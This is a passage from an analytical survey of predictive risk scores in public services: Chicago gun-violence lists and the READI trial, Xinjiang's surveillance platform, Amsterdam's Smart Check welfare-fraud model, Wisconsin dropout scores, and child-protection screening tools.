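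Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 were shot within 18 months, which is almost 17%, or 106 times the rate for the whole city. Although Black people were heavily over-represented in the police data, the predictions for them were also about right on average. Heller and colleagues avoid calling the model fair on this basis. A programme that served only the people at the very top of the list would consist overwhelmingly of Black men, especially young ones, and include almost no women.

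The result qualifies the pessimism about predicting individual lives. The model identified a small group in extreme danger, but it could not predict which members would be shot. The top 500 included only 2% of the people shot in Chicago over the period, and a third of all victims had too little recent contact with police to receive a prediction.

As with other predictions of social outcomes, the complicated model was only modestly better than a simple one. Of the 4,244 people the full model ranked highest, 486 later became victims, compared with 419 for a linear formula with ten inputs.

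### Jobs and therapy for the people on the list

Researchers used a closely related model to find men for the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago). The programme offered 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, in which participants practised noticing and changing the quick judgments that can turn an argument into a shooting. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men from five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. About half were offered a place, and the rest were free to look for help elsewhere.

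The model picked some of the men in the trial, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods picked others, and a smaller group joined as they were leaving jail or prison. The model predicted whether a man would be a victim of gun violence or be arrested for it, so it did not entirely avoid the problem with arrests. The organisers gave community organisations publicly available information about the men the model picked and shared nothing about them with the police.

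All three ways of selecting men identified people in great danger. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. Of the men offered a place, 55% attended at least the first session. Take-up was 78% among men referred by outreach workers but 37% among those picked by the model, partly because outreach workers often could not find the men it picked.

The programme did not significantly change the index that Bhatt and colleagues had chosen in advance as their main measure of its success (p = 0.26). The index combined shooting and homicide victimisations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides were 65% lower among participants than among comparable men in the control group, or 2.2 fewer per 100 men. That difference was borderline significant on its own (p = 0.05), but not after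 adjusting for the testing of three outcomes (p = 0.13). Victimisations were 12% lower and arrests for other serious violence 11% higher, but both estimates were too imprecise to show whether either had changed.

Men referred by outreach workers did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimisations by 43%, with adjusted p-values of 0.03 and 0.08. Bhatt and colleagues planned this comparison of referral routes before seeing the results, which makes the finding more credible than a subgroup discovered afterwards. An exploratory analysis found that the improvement was confined to outreach referrals whom the model also rated as high risk. This suggests that the workers' judgement and the model's ratings each contained information the other lacked. A new trial could test this by enrolling only men who were referred by outreach workers and rated as high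 risk by the model.

It is not yet clear whether the effects lasted. Bhatt and colleagues planned to follow the men for 40 months, but *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) still reports the 20-month results. It adds interviews with participants about how the programme might work, but these cannot show whether violence stayed lower after the jobs ended.

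### What a wrong prediction costs

If 83 of the 500 people at highest predicted risk are shot, the model is wrong about the other 417, or about five people for every one it gets right. The harm from these errors depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged.

Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the READI trial saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or 4 to 18 times its cost, which implies a cost of roughly $50,000 each. Offering all 500 people a place in a similar programme would therefore cost about $25 million. If the programme halved their risk, it would prevent about 42 shootings, at some $600,000 each. Heller and colleagues value the harm from one gunshot injury at $2.3 million, so the benefits would far exceed the cost, even though about $21 million would go to people who would not have been shot anyway.

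Halving the risk is an assumption, however. With the 12% reduction that Bhatt and colleagues measured, the programme would prevent ten shootings at $2.5 million each and roughly break even, counting only the benefit to victims, and the true effect on victims could be zero. Either way, the 417 have lost nothing and received a job. The errors mainly harm people who needed a place and did not get one. A badly handled offer could also stigmatise or endanger someone, as Heller and colleagues warn, for example if rivals learned why he had received it.

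Now suppose that police use the same list to decide whom to detain. The 417 would lose their freedom because of something that would never have happened to them. The model correctly predicted that the other 83 would be victims. Detaining them might keep them away from a gunman, but it would punish them for being in danger. Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, because detaining people on the list would be unjust even when the prediction was correct. Some likely victims are also likely offenders, but Heller and colleagues say their results give no basis for treating the two risks as interchangeable, and they advise against using the predictions to target policing.

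Many real responses to these predictions are less helpful than a job offer but less severe than detention. In Chicago, a warning visit from the police could lead to heavier charges later, even though the visit itself may seem harmless. An estimate of the harm from an error therefore has to include everything the institution may do with the record afterwards, including uses that the system's designers did not plan.

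### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Police in Xinjiang have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform since the mid-2010s. It combines data on the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Xinjiang is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to one million. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, is based on a copy of the app officials use to receive the platform's instructions. A German security company reverse-engineered the app to find out what officials were told to do. The investigators could not log in or examine the central system, so they learned much more about the instructions than about how the platform chose people.

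The app treated many kinds of ordinary behaviour as suspicious. It sent officials to investigate people who used more electricity than normal, drove a car registered to someone else, stayed abroad "for too long" or had a phone the system could no longer trace. Officials had to check whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, and question people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number. One description of suspicious conduct included rarely using the front door.

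An official who received such an alert questioned the person, filled in a form and recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could receive instructions through the app to collect more information about someone, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest. Those affected had no formal way to find out what information the system held about them. One man's identity card began to set off alarms after his release from detention. He asked the police whether he should just stay at home, and they told him that would be better.

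Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture that named more than 2,000 detainees, whom the platform had apparently flagged, and gave the reasons for their detention. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang it and found that it was her sister's. Officials had detained one man for reasons that included studying the Quran in the 1980s. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but did not accuse any of those people of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative.

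The list comes from an anonymous source, although Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it and two outside experts judged it authentic. It contains only people who were detained, so it cannot show how many people the platform flagged but officials did not detain. But it is a good guide to the reasons officials considered sufficient for detention, none of which was a prediction that anyone had checked.

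The Chinese government says that aggressive surveillance is necessary to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism, and that its systems target criminals "with precision". It also defends the camps as vocational training centres, according to an AFP report in the Oudtshoorn Courant (2020). Xinjiang had suffered serious violence, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. But even if all of them were guilty and had ended up in the camps, they would have made up little more than 1% of a million detainees.

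The system could do this damage without being accurate. An official told Human Rights Watch that the authorities first arrested people for offences such as spreading terrorist videos, but later set quotas. Officials then detained people who drank, argued with neighbours or seemed lazy, and accused them of extremism. Checks on flagged people also became a formality in which officials asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. The flags gave officials people to investigate and reasons to record. No court reviewed those reasons, and no official had to show that a detainee would otherwise have become violent.

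Better predictions might even have sent more people to the camps, because much of what the authorities looked for, such as unauthorised study of the Quran, was peaceful behaviour that they wanted to stamp out.

It is doubtful whether the platform counts as predictive optimisation in the strict sense. The state-owned company that built it advertised a system to predict terrorism, but Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple "if a, then b" rules, and could not tell how far the central system used more advanced methods. The case is therefore weak evidence about machine learning itself, but better evidence of what a government can do with a system that monitors everyone and produces lists. A more sophisticated model could replace the simple rules without changing the camps.

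### What the comparison can isolate

Choosing the right target helps less than the contrast between the two Chicago lists suggests, because it makes a prediction easier to trust but doesn't limit how people use it. Heller and colleagues had good reasons to predict victims, and doing so let them check their model for racial bias. But the police department's 2013 model also predicted victims, and officers still used its list to look for suspects. A law against predicting who will commit a crime might not cover a list of likely victims that police use to look for suspects.

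How a list is used seems to matter more, and Chicago allows a fairly close comparison. READI recruited between 2017 and 2020, and the police programme was still running for much of that time. Both relied on police records. Almost all the men in the READI trial had been arrested before, so many of them presumably had a police risk score too. The same man could therefore be a candidate for tougher prosecution under the police programme and for a job under READI.

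The two programmes differed more clearly in what they did than in their measured results. Neither study found a significant fall in shootings or killings across the whole group it covered. Arrests for shootings rose in the study of the police list and fell in the READI study, but the fall is better evidence about behaviour. Police knew who was on their own list and searched it for suspects, so the extra arrests may reflect police attention. READI did not tell police whom its model had picked, so fewer arrests are more likely to mean fewer shootings. The programmes also used different models in different years, and READI spent far more on each person. Nobody has run a direct test, which would take one list and randomly assign people on it to receive either a job offer or a police visit.

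Xinjiang differs from Chicago in many ways, and no single difference can explain the different outcomes. One plausible factor is that the people who held the list in Chicago faced more limits. Chicago's police faced scrutiny from an inspector general, outside researchers and a newspaper that fought a long legal battle for the data. These checks were slow, and the programme ran for more than six years, but they exposed its faults. The department also could not detain hundreds of thousands of people because of a score. In Xinjiang, the officials who acted on the flags also decided who was detained, and the courts and the press had no power to stop them.

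READI's organisers chose to keep the names from the police. This protects the men only partly, because the model was built from the police department's own records. A simple formula with ten inputs finds 86% as many future victims as the full model, so the police could make a similar list whenever they liked. Protecting the people on it requires a rule about what police may do with such a list, and someone with the power to enforce that rule.

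## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), although other counts are closer to 30,000. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The algorithm was only part of the cause. Amnesty International (2023) calls it discriminatory and says it contributed to the scandal.

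Other Dutch systems had similar faults. Rotterdam suspended a welfare-fraud model after journalists found it biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender and neighbourhood as risk factors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple set of rules that the national student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023. The rules did not involve machine learning, but they still contributed to indirect discrimination in the agency's checks on students.

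Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history and still thought it could build a fair model, which it called Smart Check. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on its performance, so it has had closer outside scrutiny than most risk scores.

### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

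Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection by catching mistakes before it paid out money it would later have to reclaim.

The model estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that nobody can predict citizens' future behaviour. That objection is weaker here than for a bail score, because an application is already right or wrong when the applicant submits it. But the labels used to train the model were still a poor measure of whether an application was right. They came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to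 subjective interpretation.

Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid indirect clues to ethnicity such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature contributes to a score. The system would flag anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

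### Measuring the bias and correcting it

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong.

Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they measured bias by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, a rate about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants. The gap was wider among people who had done nothing to justify an investigation, with 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants flagged and 25.9% of Dutch ones. But flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6% against 33.3%), so by that measure the model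 was biased against Dutch applicants. The same conflict between fairness measures arose with COMPAS.

The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers in the same way, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

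To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, which means changing how much each past case counts. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. One standard method counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that each group counts as about 50 people. Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, it counts each Western applicant as 0.83 and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. Nationality is then unrelated to deserving investigation in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to treat a trait as suspicious just because it is common among migrants. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of these four groups in the same directions.

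On the past applications, the correction nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct any other bias. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the disadvantage for full-time parents grew. Still, the model now looked fairer than the caseworkers, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate.

### The people who objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also completed a human-rights assessment. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others, did not approve.

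Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met it twice more. The council persuaded them to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. In 2024 Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* described the council's input as valuable. That is true of the details, but *Slimme Check* doesn't mention that the council had rejected the whole project.

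De Zwart warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. Elected city councillors had little chance to raise such concerns, because officials told them about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports or April to July according to the register. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

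Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations, but it flagged more applications than caseworkers had. The journalists did not report how many. It was not noticeably better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The model's bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

| Who screened the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
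|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it seems. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. That would have prevented the city from comparing the two on the same applications. If so, the city compared the model's results with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

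In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's head of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's staff wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but they could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. Groot Wassink later told councillors that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

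### How a corrected bias can reverse

Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. In general, though, reweighting balances errors for the mix of people in the old data, and that balance can fail when the mix changes.

In a hypothetical example, a corrected model reacts to only two traits, and nobody has both. It wrongly flags 10% of people who have moved house often and 20% of people who have claimed benefits before. In the old data, 60% of non-Dutch applicants had moved often and 20% had claimed before. Among Dutch applicants, 20% had moved often and 40% had claimed before. The model therefore wrongly flags 10% of each group and passes the city's test. In a new set of applications, only 30% of non-Dutch applicants have moved often, but nothing else has changed, including the model's code. The model now wrongly flags 7% of non-Dutch applicants and still 10% of Dutch ones,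 so it has become biased against Dutch people.

More than half of the past cases used to train Amsterdam's model were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will predict that far too many live applications need investigating, which probably explains why this one flagged too many. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the cut-off above 0.56 would easily have fixed that problem, but not the bias.

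The training data also contained only people someone had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and the model would have learned to treat traits common among Dutch applicants as signs of innocence. That could explain why the first model and the caseworkers erred in opposite directions, though nobody has tested this explanation.

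Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, a gap of 22%. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pilot in seven. The city was right not to declare the model fair on this evidence, which also did not firmly show that the model was unfair to women.

### Unfixable, well tested or wrongly aimed

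De Zwart thinks the model had "unfixable problems", and that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on a fundamentally bad idea. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which calls for a ban on such profiling, argues more generally that technical fixes can never remove all the bias, because it comes from the society that produced the data. Smart Check partly supports this argument, since a well-funded team corrected one bias and made another worse. But Amnesty International also argues that systems trained on past social data inevitably target historically marginalised groups, whereas in the pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than migrants. One pilot with a badly set cut-off and unrepresentative training data also cannot show that a better model is impossible.

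Others could fairly say that the testing worked. Amsterdam found the problem within months and stopped, whereas Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. For the pilot to work as a safeguard, someone had to count errors by group, and someone with the power to stop the project had to be willing to use it. Some applicants still faced needless investigations during the test. Amsterdam also applied the safeguard only to the software. When the pilot ended, applications went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that going back to them was also a decision.

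The Participation Council wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants, which a fairer distribution of wrong flags would not have done. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. More safeguards might not have persuaded claimants to accept the model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI among those affected, and did not overcome their basic rejection of its use in welfare decisions. However, the city was already investigating applicants and would keep doing so without the model. A model that actually halved needless investigations would have helped claimants, even if its aim was still to find suspects.

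The city could settle some of this with a better experiment. It could investigate a random sample of applications and have two investigators judge each file separately. It could then estimate how common errors were in each group and how much the labels depended on the investigator. After retraining the model on that sample, the city could randomly assign several thousand new applications to the model or to caseworkers. If new biases kept appearing after each correction, and were worse than the caseworkers', de Zwart's view would be much stronger. If the model stayed fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers, the problem would have been the first version, and the pilot would have been a good reason to continue.

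To test whether the model should have been used to find people to help rather than people to investigate, the city could offer some flagged applicants help with their forms, investigate others, and compare the remaining errors, delays and debts. If help prevented as many wrong payments as investigation did, there would be little reason to investigate most flagged applicants. No experiment can show whether it is acceptable to investigate people because they resemble others who made mistakes, even when doing so saves money.

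### What the Dutch authorities did next

Amsterdam has planned part of the first experiment. In a 2024 letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city government promised a pilot that would add random checks to its suspicion-based ones to find out whether bias influences its staff. By mid-2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times. The same letter describes a move from control towards trust, in which staff treat an application as a request for help and do not call people fraudsters over small mistakes. National law limits the city's freedom to do this by obliging it to punish claimants.

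The city also abolished the Participation Council, following a December 2023 proposal recorded in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). Nothing in the decision links this to Smart Check. But Gemeente Amsterdam's 2025 rules for a successor council bar former members, so it will not include the people who had argued with the city about the model.

Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Dutch police stopped using a system they had used for more than ten years to predict where and when burglaries and robberies would happen. Other bodies are instead working on a national technical agreement on how to check profiling algorithms for discrimination, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026). The report adds that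 lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far the statistical measures match the legal test, so a model could pass an agreed statistical check and still be illegal.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applications. But since July 2025 the city has used an algorithm, described in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, to pick out requests for municipal tax relief from people whose incomes and savings are low enough to qualify. An employee makes the final decision.

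## Risk scores meant to direct help: school dropout and child protection

A score that directs help, like Amsterdam's tool for tax relief, seems much safer than one that picks out suspects, but it can still use up money and staff time without helping anyone. In child protection, the help also begins with an investigation, which may end with a family losing a child. American schools and child-protection agencies have used such scores for years, and researchers have checked several against what later happened to the children.

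### Wisconsin's dropout scores

In 2012, Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated how likely each public-school student in grades 5 to 8 was to graduate on time. The system was part of an effort to narrow gaps in graduation rates. About 90% of the state's students finish high school in the expected four years, but in 2019–20 only 75% of Black students did, compared with 94% of white students.

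Wisconsin produced the scores by training a new model for each grade every year, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). The models used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, race, family income and school size. Each model could learn only from students old enough to have finished school, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data on children who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

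According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of students twice a year, with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high. The state advised schools to start with the students marked red but did not require it. Schools also chose what help to give, such as tutoring or counselling.

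The colours did sort students by risk. About 97% of green students graduated on time, 83% of yellow ones and just under 70% of red ones. However, the scores were too pessimistic, and more so for white students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of around 35% and other students around 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached these white students before the others, although both groups needed help equally.

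Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just either side of a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. The state allowed a margin of about 3 points around most scores and marked students red if even the top of that range was below 78.5%. A student who scored 75.4% was therefore red, and one who scored 75.6% was yellow. Students this close to the cut-off hardly differ except in their label, so if those marked red graduate more often, the likely cause is the label and whatever help it prompted.

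Among 1,888 students near this cut-off, a red label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with a yellow one. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. For yellow against green, the estimate was 2.2 points, and the interval again included zero. A gain of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no gain. Even a real gap between red and yellow students could overstate the benefit if counsellors had limited time and took some of it from yellow students to help red ones.

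Randomised trials of similar systems were too short to measure graduation. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 schools that found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also found less course failure.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, and continues a history of stigmatising the "dropout". Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee, told The Markup (2023), which ran the original investigation, that listing children as high risk labels them before they have had a chance. If the label discouraged students badly, red students near the cut-off should have graduated less often than yellow ones. The estimate is that they graduated more often, and a fall of more than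 2 points looks unlikely. But a student can be humiliated and still graduate, and because yellow is also a label, the comparison doesn't show how students would have done without one.

### Whole schools or individual students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average maths scores and local income. From about 40,000 students outside its training data, each model picked the 11% it rated most at risk. Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked.

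They argue that this difference hardly matters. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, it helps a student with a 68% chance as much as one with a 61% chance. Each list contains about 4,400 students, so tutoring either group would produce about 220 extra graduates.

The conclusion depends on that assumption about tutoring. Suppose instead that it works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time. The full model's list has about 1,716 of these students and the school-level list about 1,408, so tutoring would produce roughly 215 extra graduates from the first list and 176 from the second. The effect of tutoring is too uncertain to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

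School-level targeting also needs no detailed records on individual children, and it can direct money to smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup that targeting schools was a much more "actionable" way to improve graduation. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, so the state already knows which schools to start with. But struggling students in good schools get overlooked.

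The result may not carry over to other places or services. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) studied door-to-door outreach to tenants at risk of eviction in St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Visiting only high-risk homes reached considerably more of these tenants than canvassing whole neighbourhoods, because the risk was more scattered than the city's segregation suggested. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) shows mathematically that helping whole groups tends to be more efficient than targeting individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality is high and individual outcomes are hard to predict.

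### Georgia State's advisers

In a randomised trial of advising with automatic alerts at Georgia State University, 68% of students offered the programme had graduated after six years, compared with 61% of the others. Liu and colleagues contrast this gain with Wisconsin's weak result.

The alerts were only one part of the help students received. According to Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the independent evaluation, each student had a dedicated adviser, and most advisers started with no more than 150 students, far fewer than usual. Advisers helped students plan their degrees and stepped in when an alert showed that a student was going off course. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that advisers also used their meetings to identify students who needed support. The comparison group received only ordinary advising, so the trial cannot show how much the same advisers would have achieved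 without the alerts.

Georgia State was also only one of 11 universities in the trial. Across all 10,037 students, 70% graduated whether or not they were offered the programme. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a review by one of the funders, judges the study well conducted, so the overall null result deserves as much attention as Georgia State's gain. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of at least one university showing a gain as statistically strong as Georgia State's (p = 0.018).

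The gain may well have been real, because Georgia State led the project and continued the programme for six years, while the other ten universities stopped after three. But the gain came almost entirely from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the programme and 55% without it. Ithaka S+R suggests that they benefited more because they had more contact with advisers. The difference was small, at 23 recorded interactions against 21 over four years, so it probably explains only part of the result.

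### A score for child-protection workers

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30% of them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a risk score helped.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The model relied mainly on records of the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up, and did not use the new allegation.

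The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. It randomized whether the team discussing a household could see its scores. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and were free to ignore it.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about three fewer per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them. All six kinds of visit fell, which is encouraging, but a second trial is needed because both p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

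The findings on race are less certain, because the sample included only 170 Black children. When teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores. When they could see it, the rates were about the same. The smallest group in this comparison had 23 children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by more than half, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software error.

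Oddly, the workers investigated high scorers no more often than before, and the total number of investigations did not change. But they investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who were not. A high score often meant that the agency already knew the family. In the previous year, it had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. By contrast, state law required workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

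The trial therefore supports showing workers a score, but not automating the decision. Grimon and Mills estimate from the trial's data that automatic decisions would have been worse for both safety and fairness. The law did not allow them to test this directly.

In a second trial, supervisors did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and racial disparities did not widen. Fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people had been reporting.

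### The criticism of the Allegheny tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since 2016. It estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Wang and colleagues say the tool has all seven of the flaws they list.

One criticism is that removal is a decision by officials, so the model may predict which families they tend to break up rather than which children are being abused. Another is that public agencies have more data on families who depend on them, so a poor family may look riskier than a rich one that pays for private help with the same problem. Erin Dalton, the department's director, conceded to StateScoop that the data contain biases, but said that workers make less biased decisions with the tools than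 by gut feeling alone.

The Colorado trial partly answers the first criticism. In each of the main racial groups, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, so the score reflected both harm and officials' habits. The trial provides less evidence on the second criticism, because the county was 92% white and richer than average. Grimon and Mills cite two earlier studies of such tools that found smaller racial disparities in child protection but less clear effects on children's welfare. They also acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and hospital records would miss most of that distress.

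### Highest risk or greatest benefit

The Colorado workers may have done well because they considered where a visit would make a difference, which a risk score does not show. Suppose a school can tutor two of these four students.

| Student | Risk of dropping out without tutoring | Risk with tutoring | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| C | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
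| D | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

Tutoring the two students at highest risk, A and B, reduces the expected number of dropouts by 0.35, while tutoring the two who would gain most, B and C, reduces it by 0.55. Even a perfect dropout model would give the school only the first column of figures. To fill in the others, the school needs to know how similar students do with and without tutoring, and the best way to find out is a trial.

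Choosing by benefit also has problems. Student A is in the most trouble and gets nothing, which many teachers would refuse to accept. Staff may also ignore the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which software recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, and caseworkers largely disregarded its recommendations.

### Better predictions or more places

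A third tutoring place would prevent more dropouts here than better targeting would. If the school kept picking by risk but could also tutor C, it would reduce expected dropouts by 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the best possible use of two places.

Perdomo (2024) proposed a measure for this choice, the prediction-access ratio. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) extends it to real data. Let *V* be the good a programme does, *α* the share of people it can serve, and *γ*² the share of the variation between people that its predictions explain. The ratio is (∂*V*/∂*α*) / (∂*V*/∂*γ*²), or the benefit of slightly more capacity divided by the benefit of slightly better prediction. If the ratio is 4, one more percentage point of capacity does as much good as four more points of prediction. Expanding is then the better use of money if a point of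 capacity costs less than four times as much as a point of prediction. In the simplified models of the earlier work, the ratio is very large for programmes that serve few people.

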